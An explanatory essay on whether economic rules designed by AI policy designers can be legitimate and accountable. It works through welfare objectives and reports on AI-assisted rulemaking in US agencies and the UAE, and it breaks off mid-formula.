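# Legitimacy and accountability of economic rules and institutions designed by AI

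## What is an AI-designed economic rule, and what would make it legitimate?

Economic rules determine what people owe, what they receive and how they may trade. They include income tax schedules, benefit formulas and the procedures by which governments auction radio frequencies. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. The designer knows what outcome she wants but not what the participants want, so she looks for rules under which their self-interested choices produce that outcome. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. No bidder gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to her, so the item goes to the person who values it most.

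Theorists can solve small problems of this kind with pen and paper, but larger ones quickly become too hard. Even the auction of two items to two bidders is only partly solved, according to *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, written largely by researchers at Google DeepMind. A tax system is far bigger, because millions of people change how much they work when the rates change. Some researchers therefore use machine learning to search for rules. An AI policy designer is an AI system that searches for the economic rule that scores best on a given objective; technical papers also call it the planner or the principal. Two well-known examples are the AI Economist, which learned tax brackets in a simulated economy, and Democratic AI, which learned a way of sharing out money that players of an economic game voted for. *Deep mechanism design* describes the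 field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and reports that the field's practitioners do not consider such rules ready for real use.

### One tax schedule, from objective to revision

Suppose an imaginary country wants an AI policy designer to find its next income tax schedule. The designer first needs an objective, the quantity it will maximise. Economists often write this as a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give three candidates: the sum of everyone's well-being, its geometric mean (multiply the scores of *n* people and take the *n*th root), and the well-being of the worst-off person. These can rank the same tax schedules differently. If schedule A leaves three people with well-being of 10, 6 and 2, and schedule B leaves them with 7, 5 and 4, then A has the larger sum, 18 against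 16. B has the larger geometric mean, about 5.2 against 4.9, and its worst-off person is better off, at 4 against 2. In the imaginary country, parliament picks the objective. Zhang and colleagues would have the people who live under the rule vote on the objective, although their formal set-up also allows the principal's preferences to be counted.

Economists and programmers at the finance ministry then build the simulator, a model of the economy and its people that the AI policy designer uses to test candidate rules. They decide, without a vote by anyone outside the team, how much a simulated plumber cuts her hours when her tax goes up and whether simulated people can hide income.

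The rule class is the set of rules the AI policy designer may choose from. In this example, a parliamentary committee limits it to tax rules with seven brackets, no marginal rate (the tax on the next unit earned) above 60 percent, and no differences by region or occupation. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, see good reason to let the system change only a few things, because it does not account for anything its goal and constraints leave out. Zhang and colleagues add a cap on how far the new rule may depart from a starting rule. In their notation, the AI policy designer chooses a rule φ to maximise *w*(φ, π), subject to *D*(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ, where *w* is the objective, π is how people behave under the rule, φ₀ is the starting rule, *D* measures the distance between two rules, and δ is the largest distance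 allowed.

The machine begins choosing only at this stage. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions with high rewards more likely. It needs no list of right answers, but it must divide its attempts between trying new actions (exploration) and repeating those that have worked (exploitation). In tax design, the action is a set of rates and the reward is calculated from the objective. Taxpayers adapt too, so a schedule that scored well against their old habits may do badly once those habits change. One remedy is to train in two nested loops. In the fast inner loop, simulated taxpayers learn to do as well as they can under a fixed schedule. In the slow outer loop, the AI policy designer changes the schedule based on how they ended up behaving. The result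 is the best schedule the search found, which Zhang and colleagues do not claim is the best possible.

Suppose the search returns tax rates that climb from 12 percent in the lowest bracket to 44 percent in the sixth, then drop to 41 percent in the top one. The objective, the simulator and the rule class together produced that drop, without anyone deciding on it.

The schedule has no legal force until it is adopted. In the invented country, parliament does this by an ordinary vote. Some constitutions set strict requirements. In Germany, as Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), any interference with freedom or property requires an explicit basis in a statute, and the officials who exercise public power must owe their posts to a chain of decisions that leads back to parliament, a chain that does not include a search algorithm.

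The tax agency applies the schedule. Its software calculates most bills, and its officials decide unclear cases, such as whether a payment counts as income.

Wages and habits change, so someone eventually has to revise the rates. Parliament in the example orders a fresh search every four years. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each round starts with a new vote on the objective and takes the economy as the previous round left it. Mökander and Schroeder describe a much more radical system, as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation. It would try out tax policies on the real population, watch what people do and adjust the schedule continuously. This would remove the worry that the simulator does not resemble the country but, as they acknowledge, it would also make the population experimental subjects. Adoption, application and revision would become one automatic process. Policymakers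 would settle the goal, the levers and the data at the outset and then never vote on an actual tax rate.

### Automating a rule and optimising it

Mökander and Schroeder distinguish automation, in which people write the policy and the machine carries it out, from optimisation, in which people specify the outcome they want and the machine shapes the policy. Tax agencies have long used software for automation, such as calculating tax returns. The distinction matters a good deal for legitimacy, although Mökander and Schroeder warn against making too much of it, since an optimised tax would probably also use automated collection.

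Parliament can read an automated tax rule before voting on it, and a software error is a departure from that known text. An optimised tax has no earlier text to check the result against. A citizen who thinks the 41 percent rate is wrong has to argue that the objective was bad, that the simulator modelled the country inaccurately, or that the search missed something better, and all of these are harder to show than an arithmetic error.

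The arguments for automating the application of rules do not automatically support letting AI design them either. Mökander and Schroeder accept the argument in Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) that machines that apply rules uniformly free citizens from the whims of individual officials, and so deserve support for the same reasons as the rule of law. But that argument leaves open who should write the rules. Mökander and Schroeder are much warier of optimisation, chiefly because one formalised goal crowds out other political values. Engel adds that a technology that can produce very fine-grained rules shifts power from the administrators who used to interpret general rules to whoever designs the new ones.

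### Legitimacy, accountability and contestability

A rule or institution is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to be obeyed. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) writes in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* that an argument for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with a person's own preferences. For example, a dentist in the sixth bracket pays 44 percent on her next unit of income, while a richer neighbour pays 41. She would rather pay less and thinks the lower rate on higher incomes is absurd. The schedule is legitimate if evading the tax would still be wrong, regardless of the risk of a fine.

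Whether she and her fellow citizens *regard* it as rightful is a separate question, that of perceived legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) associates this descriptive sense with the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its participants believed in it. Voters can like a tax schedule that rests on a doctored simulator or distrust a sound one, and Engel observes that the public often fails to notice both good and bad government. A poll in favour of the AI-designed tax would therefore be evidence only of perceived legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy still matters, because a tax depends on people paying without direct enforcement. In the research Engel reviews, the strongest influence on whether people comply with the law is how the administration or the courts have treated them or someone close to them.

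Accountability is easier to test for. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is a person or an organisation, so under this definition the finance minister can fill the role but the AI policy designer cannot. Publishing the code is not enough, because transparency alone does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because accountability in Bovens's sense requires actors to explain what they have already done.

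Suppose the finance committee asks the minister why the top tax rate is lower than the one beneath it. Answering "the search found it" explains the rate in a sense but does not justify it. To justify it, she would have to say which assumption about high earners produced the drop, why her ministry believed that assumption, and why the objective was worth pursuing given what it sacrifices. The committee must also be able to act if her answer is poor. For Bovens, accountability differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences, which can include blocking or amending the decision itself.

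The dentist has played no part in that hearing. Contestability means that affected people like her can challenge a rule, or its application to them, before someone with the power to change it. She might argue that the agency miscounted her income, or that the drop in the top rate is indefensible. An appeals officer can correct her bill but has no authority to rewrite the rate schedule, so a country may offer her a good remedy for the miscount without offering any for the rate.

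### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf bases his account of where a duty to pay might come from on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that binding decisions should originate in citizens' authentic preferences, so that citizens obey laws they have in some sense given themselves. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. It also requires protections, such as constitutional rights and independent courts, against a majority that abuses its power.

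The invented schedule has some input legitimacy, since an elected parliament chose the objective and later voted on the rates. Much of that legitimacy comes from the vote on the rates, because a citizen who favoured helping the worst-off has not thereby agreed to a 44 percent rate, which depends on a simulator she has never seen. But Scharpf argues that majority rule, if preferences are all that justify it, has to assume that the majority cares about the minority's welfare. Otherwise, if the sixth bracket contains 4 percent of voters, the other 96 percent could load the tax onto them.

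The AI policy designer looks strong on output legitimacy because it is built to find rules that perform well, but that performance is measured in a simulator. It will be clear only after some years of tax returns whether the schedule pays for schools and leaves poor households better off in the actual country. The search's scores also can't show whether the schedule respects the dentist's rights unless somebody wrote those rights into the objective or the rule class.

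The political scientist Vivien Schmidt, writing about the European Union, uses the term "throughput legitimacy" for the quality of the process between the vote and the result. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she judges it by whether the process is effective, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation, and whether those who run it are accountable. For the tax schedule, that means asking whether the ministry published its assumptions about how people respond to tax, and whether trade unions and small firms could dispute them before the search began.

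Schmidt also suggests that the three kinds do not compensate for one another equally. Good results may make up for limited participation, and participation for mediocre results. Good procedure is unlikely to make the public overlook a failure in either, but incompetent, corrupt or biased procedure discredits both. This is an argument from European cases, not a measured effect, but it plausibly applies here. Suppose a leak reveals that the ministry ran the search two hundred times with different assumptions until it got a schedule that suited its own supporters. Even if Parliament's vote was properly counted and the revenue is coming in, few people would be reassured.

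### Why efficiency and legitimacy come apart

A schedule is efficient if it achieves its objective at less cost than the alternatives. Suppose the minister instead lets a contractor choose the objective and imposes the result by decree, under a power that parliament granted for emergencies. If the schedule performs just as the simulator predicted, it has some claim to output legitimacy, but the dentist can still fairly ask what entitles the minister and a contractor to set her taxes.

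Philosophers disagree about whether a just rule can be illegitimate because of how it was imposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Philip Pettit, who holds that a state that imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate however just that order is, with John Rawls, who holds that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. A high score would not be enough to make the decree legitimate on either view. If Pettit is right that even justice cannot make up for how a rule was imposed, a high score cannot either. Rawls's claim covers only just institutions, and a schedule can score highest on total well-being by placing a heavy burden on a few people.

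In the more familiar reverse case, parliament debates the AI-designed schedule in public, rejects it, and keeps the old tax with its deduction for vineyards, which is a waste of money according to the simulator. It does so because the vineyard owners are well organised and the coalition needs their party. Scharpf treats this as the standing weakness of government by consensus, because the search for wide agreement may block any effective solution where interests conflict. People are still obliged to pay the old tax. Even Rawls, who ties legitimacy closely to justice, allows that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, and a wasteful deduction is usually a lesser fault than injustice. There is presumably a limit, since Scharpf also expects democratic government to be able to solve common problems. A parliament that kept protecting vineyards until it could no longer pay for hospitals would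 have a much weaker claim to the dentist's taxes.

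## Do governments already use AI to make economic rules?

Some do, but not in the way the imaginary finance ministry did. US agencies use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort public comments on proposed rules and to draft new rules. A team close to the White House has also brought the housing department a tool that recommends which existing rules to delete. The United Arab Emirates is developing a system that would track how its laws work and suggest changes. Few of these rules set taxes or benefits, but rules on mortgages, housing and transport also cost some people money and save money for others.

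### Sorting public comments

An American agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and give reasons for its final decision. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out these steps and lets courts throw out a rule if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. A complex proposal can attract tens of thousands of comments, so officials want help reading them.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each commenter as a supporter, an opponent or neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their tone. Its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, says this is speeding up rulemaking, according to *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026).

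Officials still choose and write the rule, but how software sorts letters about it can affect what they choose. Suppose a credit union welcomes a proposed lending rule but adds, on page nine, that one definition would make its cheapest loan illegal. If software files the letter under "support", which is accurate in a sense, officials may never see the objection. Former federal officials told Lee that courts could overturn rules made with the help of AI. The agency has to show its reasoning, and it is generally impossible to tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

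Outsiders may not know that an agency used such a tool. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, sued the Education Department to find out how far it had used AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used it to review and answer comments. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026) describes the case in a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. It also reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have caused the rejection, but if an agency had used software to tally opinion on that plan, it would largely have been counting AI-generated comments.

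### Drafting the text

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of Gemini, Google's language model. The presenter typed in keywords on a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing rules and staff could do the rest, according to ProPublica, which reported the plan in January 2026 after reviewing records and interviewing six staffers. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need even a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said. He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days.

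In principle, staff would then correct the draft, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (the White House office that reviews important regulations) would examine it, and the public could normally comment. But the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Some of its technologists also see human checks as an obstacle. One of them, Justin Ubert, told a conference that many people regard humans as a "choke point", and predicted that humans would end up monitoring exchanges between AI systems. Another, Ankur Saini, made a similar case in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, but he was discussing inspections of trucking companies, which involve enforcing rules rather than writing them.

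It is unclear how much the department has used AI to write rules. ProPublica's one concrete example, an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, came from a single staffer who had been briefed on the matter. Most of the department's rules concern safety, so this is at best indirect evidence about economic rules.

The offices of members of Congress increasingly use ChatGPT and Claude to write bills, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which relays reporting by Politico. The lawyers who check drafts for the House of Representatives say that fixing these bills takes longer than writing them from scratch would have. A former head of the lawyers' office said that AI can't determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by $1,000, whereas a $1,000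 deduction cuts her taxable income by $1,000, which saves her only $220 if her tax rate is 22 percent. Some drafts also defined "state" in a way that would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from federal programmes.

Lawyers can catch mistakes of this kind, and Congress still has to vote on the bill. Congressional staff also reportedly know less about their own bills than they used to, because they no longer have to learn a subject to write a bill about it, and this problem is harder to fix. If staff never worked out why the bill offers a credit instead of a deduction, the member of Congress they work for will struggle to justify that choice, as accountability requires.

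### Recommending what to delete

In summer 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's rules cover areas such as legal aid in foreclosures and sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. SweetREX reviews each section of the regulations, assesses whether a statute requires it, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. HUD employees then record whether they agree.

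HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which contains the instructions for those employees, describes deletion as "the default case". An employee should write three or four sentences explaining why a section is essential to keep it when the tool would delete it, but only about one sentence to delete a section that the tool would keep. The software then drafts the legal documents, lawyers edit them, and the White House office reviews them. After the public comments, the software groups the comments by argument, the lawyers select the arguments they consider relevant, and the software drafts the final rule within minutes.

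The agency's own teams formally make all the decisions, as DOGE's presentation emphasizes. But suppose an employee has a week to review 200 sections and the tool recommends deleting 150 of them. She can approve a deletion with a click, but to reject one she has to write a paragraph that her superiors may question. If she has doubts about 30 deletions, she will probably contest only a handful.

The tool also judges regulations on economic policy grounds. DOGE wrote nine criteria for it, in a prompt of more than 8,000 words. Some are legal, such as whether a regulation has a clear basis in the statute. Others concern economic policy, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it places an undue burden on small businesses. No statute specifies how much a landlord's repair bill should count against a tenant's safety, so someone has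 to make that judgement, and here a language model makes the first attempt.

This puts SweetREX somewhere between automation and optimisation, in Mökander and Schroeder's terms. People described the kind of rule they wanted to remove, and SweetREX looked for matches. But it based its recommendations on the text of the regulations, without testing each deletion in a simulated housing market. According to the presentation, the drafting stage would include a basic estimate of economic impact, with a more complex one to follow, but this stage came after staff had reviewed what to delete.

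It is not known whether HUD changed any rule on the tool's advice. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a source familiar with the documents says that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal, would confirm whether it did. HUD did not answer questions about the tool and does not list it in its public inventory of AI uses.

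DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates products such as mortgages and credit cards. The claim appears in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. If the claim is right, this is the clearest American case of AI-written economic rules. But it is second-hand, and Goodwin and Salem do not identify any of the rules, so it needs better evidence. Their point about procurement is stronger. SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, and the government usually buys such software on ordinary commercial terms, which give it little power to demand details of how a model was trained. An agency might then have to defend a rule in court without being able to find out what had influenced the advice behind it.

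### Who answers for the output

The most informative ruling so far concerns grants rather than rules. In 2025 two DOGE staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged, among others, a grant to a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an inclusive experience. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and used them to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

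*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling in which a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT merely provided context for the decisions, but the court rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion. This ruling about grants does not bind every court that may review a tax or lending rule, but its reasoning would apply to such rules quite easily. A minister who picks the objective, approves the simulator and signs the result could hardly argue that the AI's search was responsible for the rule.

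The court could reason this way because it had the exchange with ChatGPT. People who challenge a regulation may have no comparable record. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that federal agencies use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases. A company that suspects a chatbot wrote a rule it has to follow therefore cannot easily prove it. The presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, makes this even harder. Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rulemaking, but she thinks people should make the policy decisions. If nobody discloses which parts the AI wrote, a court cannot tell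 whether an agency respected that limit.

### Tracking effects and suggesting changes

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Its government announced that it would use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones, The Decoder reported. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, the AI would use a database of laws, court judgments and government services to track how laws affect society and suggest updates. Officials project that using AI could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent.

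A system like this would take over part of the decision about when and how a law should change, which the American drafting and sorting tools leave to officials. It also resembles Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment about continuously adjusted taxes, but is milder because the Emirati AI would only suggest changes. How much protection that offers would depend on how closely officials examined the suggestions, and a faster cycle would give them less time for each one. Businesses would also have less time to adjust to each change. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* expects the rules businesses follow to change more often if the plan goes ahead.

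The UAE's regulatory intelligence ecosystem is still a plan. The cabinet's secretariat set it out in a white paper written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC and presented at Davos in January 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* describes the system as still under development, and its headline says that AI-enabled governance must stay based on the rule of law and led by humans. The same page reports that the country has updated 90 percent of its federal legislation, but this was groundwork for the new system and isn't evidence of what the AI can do.

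### What the developers say about readiness

Researchers who build AI policy designers have been more cautious than the officials who use language models. Tacchetti and colleagues reported that practitioners did not consider AI-designed mechanisms ready for the real world, and singled out wealth redistribution and public health as areas for particular caution. As researchers at an AI company, they had little obvious reason to undersell the technology.

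Their review appeared in June 2025, but the journal had accepted it in July 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Its judgement may therefore be out of date in some respects, but more powerful software alone does not solve several of the problems behind it. For example, the AI Economist's tax schedule took more than 50 percent of additional income at every income level and up to 80 percent from lower earners, which few governments would consider. The review also warns that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a mechanism may change that behaviour to sway the result. A more capable system might cope better with taxpayers who do this, but showing that it did would require evidence from real taxpayers.

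In none of these cases did a government adopt an economic rule that an AI optimiser found. None of the American tools searches for the rule that scores best on a stated objective, and the Emirati system is unfinished. It is harder to rule out that a government somewhere has adopted such a rule. SweetREX's instructions became public because Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, filed freedom-of-information requests. A tax schedule from an optimiser could be even harder to detect, because a list of rates looks the same however the finance ministry chose them.

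## What should the AI maximise, and who should choose it?

Someone must give an AI policy designer an objective before it can search for a policy. Engineers typically take the objective as given and ask only whether a machine can compute the best policy, as Rawat observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). That is reasonable for a robot arm, but a tax objective determines how large a loss to a dentist is acceptable in exchange for a gain to a cleaner, and people disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

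### Welfare weights

Economists describe these trade-offs with welfare weights. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the well-being of each of *n* people, and let F be their social welfare function. Kasy (2023), in *The political economy of AI*, defines the welfare weight of person *i* as a derivative:

ωᵢ = ∂F/∂vᵢ

Person *i*'s weight is how much F rises when that person's well-being rises slightly and everyone else's stays the same. If the cleaner's weight is 2 and the dentist's is 1, a small gain for the cleaner makes up for a loss to the dentist of up to twice the size. Kasy notes that there is no objective way to pick the weights. Someone also has to decide who the *n* people are, which could include only citizens, all residents, or future generations as well.

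A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, giving each person a weight of 1. The function economists call Rawlsian, which simplifies John Rawls's theory of justice, equals the well-being of the worst-off person, so that person's weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

Tax agencies know people's incomes but not their well-being, so economists often write social welfare in terms of income. A common version is the isoelastic function:

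W = Σ yᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

Here yᵢ is person *i*'s income and ε is called inequality aversion. (When ε is exactly 1, the function is the sum of the logarithms of income.) An extra pound to person *i* adds yᵢ^(−ε) to the total, so a pound to someone on £20,000 a year counts 5^ε times as much as a pound to someone on £100,000. It counts the same if ε is 0, 5 times as much if ε is 1, about 9.5 times if ε is 1.4, and 25 times if ε is 2. As ε rises without limit, the ranking of policies approaches the Rawlsian one.

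Small differences in ε can change the decision. Suppose a reform costs the higher earner £7 for every £1 that reaches the lower earner, because some of the money goes on administration and the higher earner works less. An AI policy designer would reject this reform with ε at 1 and accept it with ε at 1.4.

People use ε to express two different claims. One is that money matters less to people the more they have. This is at least partly a factual claim, and a utilitarian who gives everyone's well-being equal weight can accept it. The other is the moral claim that well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone badly off. If the finance minister says that ε is 1.4, the committee should ask which she means. An economist can answer for the factual claim by defending the data, but an elected politician is better placed to answer for the moral claim because no data could settle it.

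### The AI Economist's first objective

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI policy designer to set taxes for four or ten simulated agents who gather materials, trade and build houses. They list the designer's freedom to choose any objective as an advantage, and they tested two objectives.

They call the first one utilitarian. Each agent's utility depends on the coins it holds, C, and the labour it has done, L:

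u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

The objective is a weighted average of these utilities, with weights proportional to 1/C. A classical utilitarian would weight every agent equally.

Nearly all of the priority that the objective gives poorer agents comes from weights the researchers chose rather than from how the agents value money. Under the utility formula alone, an extra coin is worth C^(−0.23) to an agent with C coins, so an agent with a fifth of another's coins gets only about 1.4 times as much utility from one more. Multiplying by the weight of 1/C gives C^(−1.23), which raises the ratio to about 7.2.

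The paper also describes these weights in two ways. Its main text bases them on income before tax, but its methods section bases them on the coins an agent holds, including any received through redistribution. An agent that earned little but received a lot from other people's taxes would have a high weight under the first definition and a lower one under the second. A parliament would probably debate at length whether to treat such an agent as poor.

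The ratio of 7.2 holds only if the weights stay fixed when the coins change, but if we take the formula in the methods section literally, the weights change too. The objective can then fall when one agent becomes better off and none becomes worse off. Suppose one agent has 10 coins, another has 100, and neither has done any work. The objective is about 9.75. If the richer agent's holdings double to 200 and the poorer agent still has 10, the objective falls to about 9.64, because the richer agent's high utility now counts for less in the average. Zheng and colleagues presumably did not intend this, and it may have had little effect on their results. But a legislature could easily approve "average well-being, with more weight on the poor" without noticing that the formula could penalise a harmless gain.

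### Equality times productivity

The second objective multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − N/(N−1) × Gini, where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. This makes equality 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything.

It sounds like a balance between two things that most people want, but it also implies a particular set of weights. In this simulation, all tax revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares, so total income is the same before and after tax, and both factors use the same coins. To find the weights, list the agents' incomes from poorest to richest and let Y be their total. The Gini index is the sum of the income gaps between all pairs of agents, divided by N × Y. Multiplying equality by productivity therefore gives:

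objective = Y − (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (N − 1)

Now give one more coin to the agent ranked *i* from the bottom. Y rises by 1. The coin widens the gap between this agent and each of the *i* − 1 agents below, and narrows the gap with each of the N − *i* agents above. The sum of the gaps therefore changes by (i − 1) − (N − i), or 2i − N − 1. The effect on the objective is:

1 − (2i − N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2(N − i)/(N − 1)

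This is the weight on agent *i*'s income. For the richest agent, *i* equals N and the weight is zero.

Four incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 show that this works. The gaps between the pairs add up to 100, so the Gini index is 100/(4 × 100), or 0.25. Equality is then 1 − (4/3 × 0.25), or two-thirds, and multiplying by the total income of 100 gives 66.7. The weights give the same result:

| Income | Rank from poorest | Weight | Weight × income |
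|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.33 | 26.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **66.7** |

If the richest person threw away 10 of her 40 coins, the total would fall, but equality would rise just enough to keep the objective at 66.7.

The AI policy designer wouldn't necessarily take everything she had. Her income pays for redistribution, and in the simulation she also buys materials from poorer agents, whose incomes fall when a high tax makes her build less. The designer therefore has reasons to keep her working, but her own benefit isn't one of them. Some people would accept ignoring a billionaire's benefit, but the rule applies to whoever is richest, even in a group where everyone is poor.

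The weights also depend only on rank. In a country of millions, the weight would be about 1 for the person in the middle and 0.02 for someone richer than 99 percent of the population. The poorest person's weight is always 2, whether she has nine-tenths of the next person's income or one-tenth. Isoelastic weights depend on how poor she is, so someone who cares mainly about severe poverty should prefer them. Weighting by rank is a respectable position, and Amartya Sen defended a very similar adjustment of national income for inequality in the 1970s. But praising both equality and productivity doesn't justify it.

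The second objective also leaves out effort. It counts only coins, while the first subtracts the labour that agents do. If a new schedule made every agent work twice as long for 1 percent more income, with the same Gini index, the score on the second objective would go up.

The choice between the two objectives affected which tax looked better. Zheng and colleagues compared a stylised version of US federal income tax with the tax recommended by a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez tax always did better on the first objective, while the US tax often did better on the second, especially with ten agents. A politician could truthfully cite the simulation in support of either tax by choosing the objective that favoured it.

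Using a language model doesn't avoid the choice of what to maximise. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to set tax rates for 50 simulated households, and claimed that this avoided reliance on "contentious welfare calculations". But they scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, measuring productivity as average wealth. If their equality measure used the same wealth figures, the richest household again had a weight of zero. The language model also had to balance the two goals each time it set the rates, and because nobody wrote down the weights it used, its choices are harder to question than a formula would be.

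Kasy argues that the public needs transparency about objectives more than about algorithms, because a complicated algorithm can have a simple objective that people can debate. This is a good argument, but the AI Economist's objectives show that publishing a formula isn't enough. A ministry should also publish how much weight the formula implicitly gives to recognisable people, such as a pensioner on £12,000 or a surgeon on £150,000.

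### Principles

One way to choose weights is to start with a moral principle. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they didn't know which place in society they would occupy. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise average well-being, which gives everyone the same weight. Rawls, at the opposite end of the range, concluded that they would put the worst-off first.

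A principle can still justify a choice, because it gives reasons that anyone can examine. The dentist can read Rawls and look for the flaw in his argument, which she can't do with a number that somebody typed in. But a good argument doesn't give its author the authority to set her taxes. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, complains that philosophers decide what a social welfare function should be like whether or not the members of society agree.

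Manski is nearly as critical of his fellow economists. Paul Samuelson, one of the founders of modern welfare economics, held that society should supply the value judgements and economists should work out their consequences. Society has never supplied a social welfare function, so economists make one up, based partly on guesses about what people value and partly on what is easy to calculate with. Manski worries that some of them pick a function because it supports the policy they already favour and then present the result as science. An AI that designs policy would make it easier to pick a function this way, since trying another objective takes only another search.

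A minister who adopts a philosopher's principle has to defend it herself. Telling the finance committee that Rawls supported it is no better than telling them that an AI's search found it.

### Generalised weights

Ordinary social welfare functions leave out much of what people think is fair. Suppose two people each have £20,000 a year. One is too ill to work more, and the other could easily earn twice as much but prefers to surf. The isoelastic function gives them the same weight, but many voters would not.

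In 2016 Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed generalised welfare weights to deal with cases like this. They specify directly how much an extra pound to each person is worth, instead of deriving it from a social welfare function. The weight can depend on anything that people consider relevant to fairness, such as whether someone was unlucky or whether she earned her money or inherited it. If gᵢ is person *i*'s weight and Δᵢ is the amount in pounds that she gains or loses, a small reform that keeps the budget balanced is an improvement when:

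Σ gᵢ × Δᵢ > 0

Suppose a reform gives the ill person £100 and takes £100 from the surfer. With weights of 3 and 1, the weighted total is 300 − 100 = 200, so the reform is worth making. With equal weights, the total is zero.

This approach can justify a tax to people who don't think income is all that matters. Parliaments already argue in these terms when they decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. Their members would have to answer for the list of relevant circumstances, but they could at least understand it.

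Generalised weights are hard for an AI policy designer to use, however. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every tax schedule the system tries, but the weights only show whether a small change from the current schedule is an improvement. The weights may then shift as people's circumstances change, and a series of apparent improvements can lead back to the original schedule. An AI could use the weights to suggest the next small reform, but there may be no best schedule. The tax agency would also have to find out who is too ill to work and who chooses leisure, and many people would prefer a cruder tax to that kind of investigation.

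### Weights inferred from existing taxes

The inverse-optimum method avoids asking anyone about fairness. Economists normally start with weights and calculate the best tax rates. Here they start with the tax rates a country already has and work out which weights would make those rates the best ones. The Saez formula that Zheng and colleagues used gives the marginal tax rate τ at a particular income:

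τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

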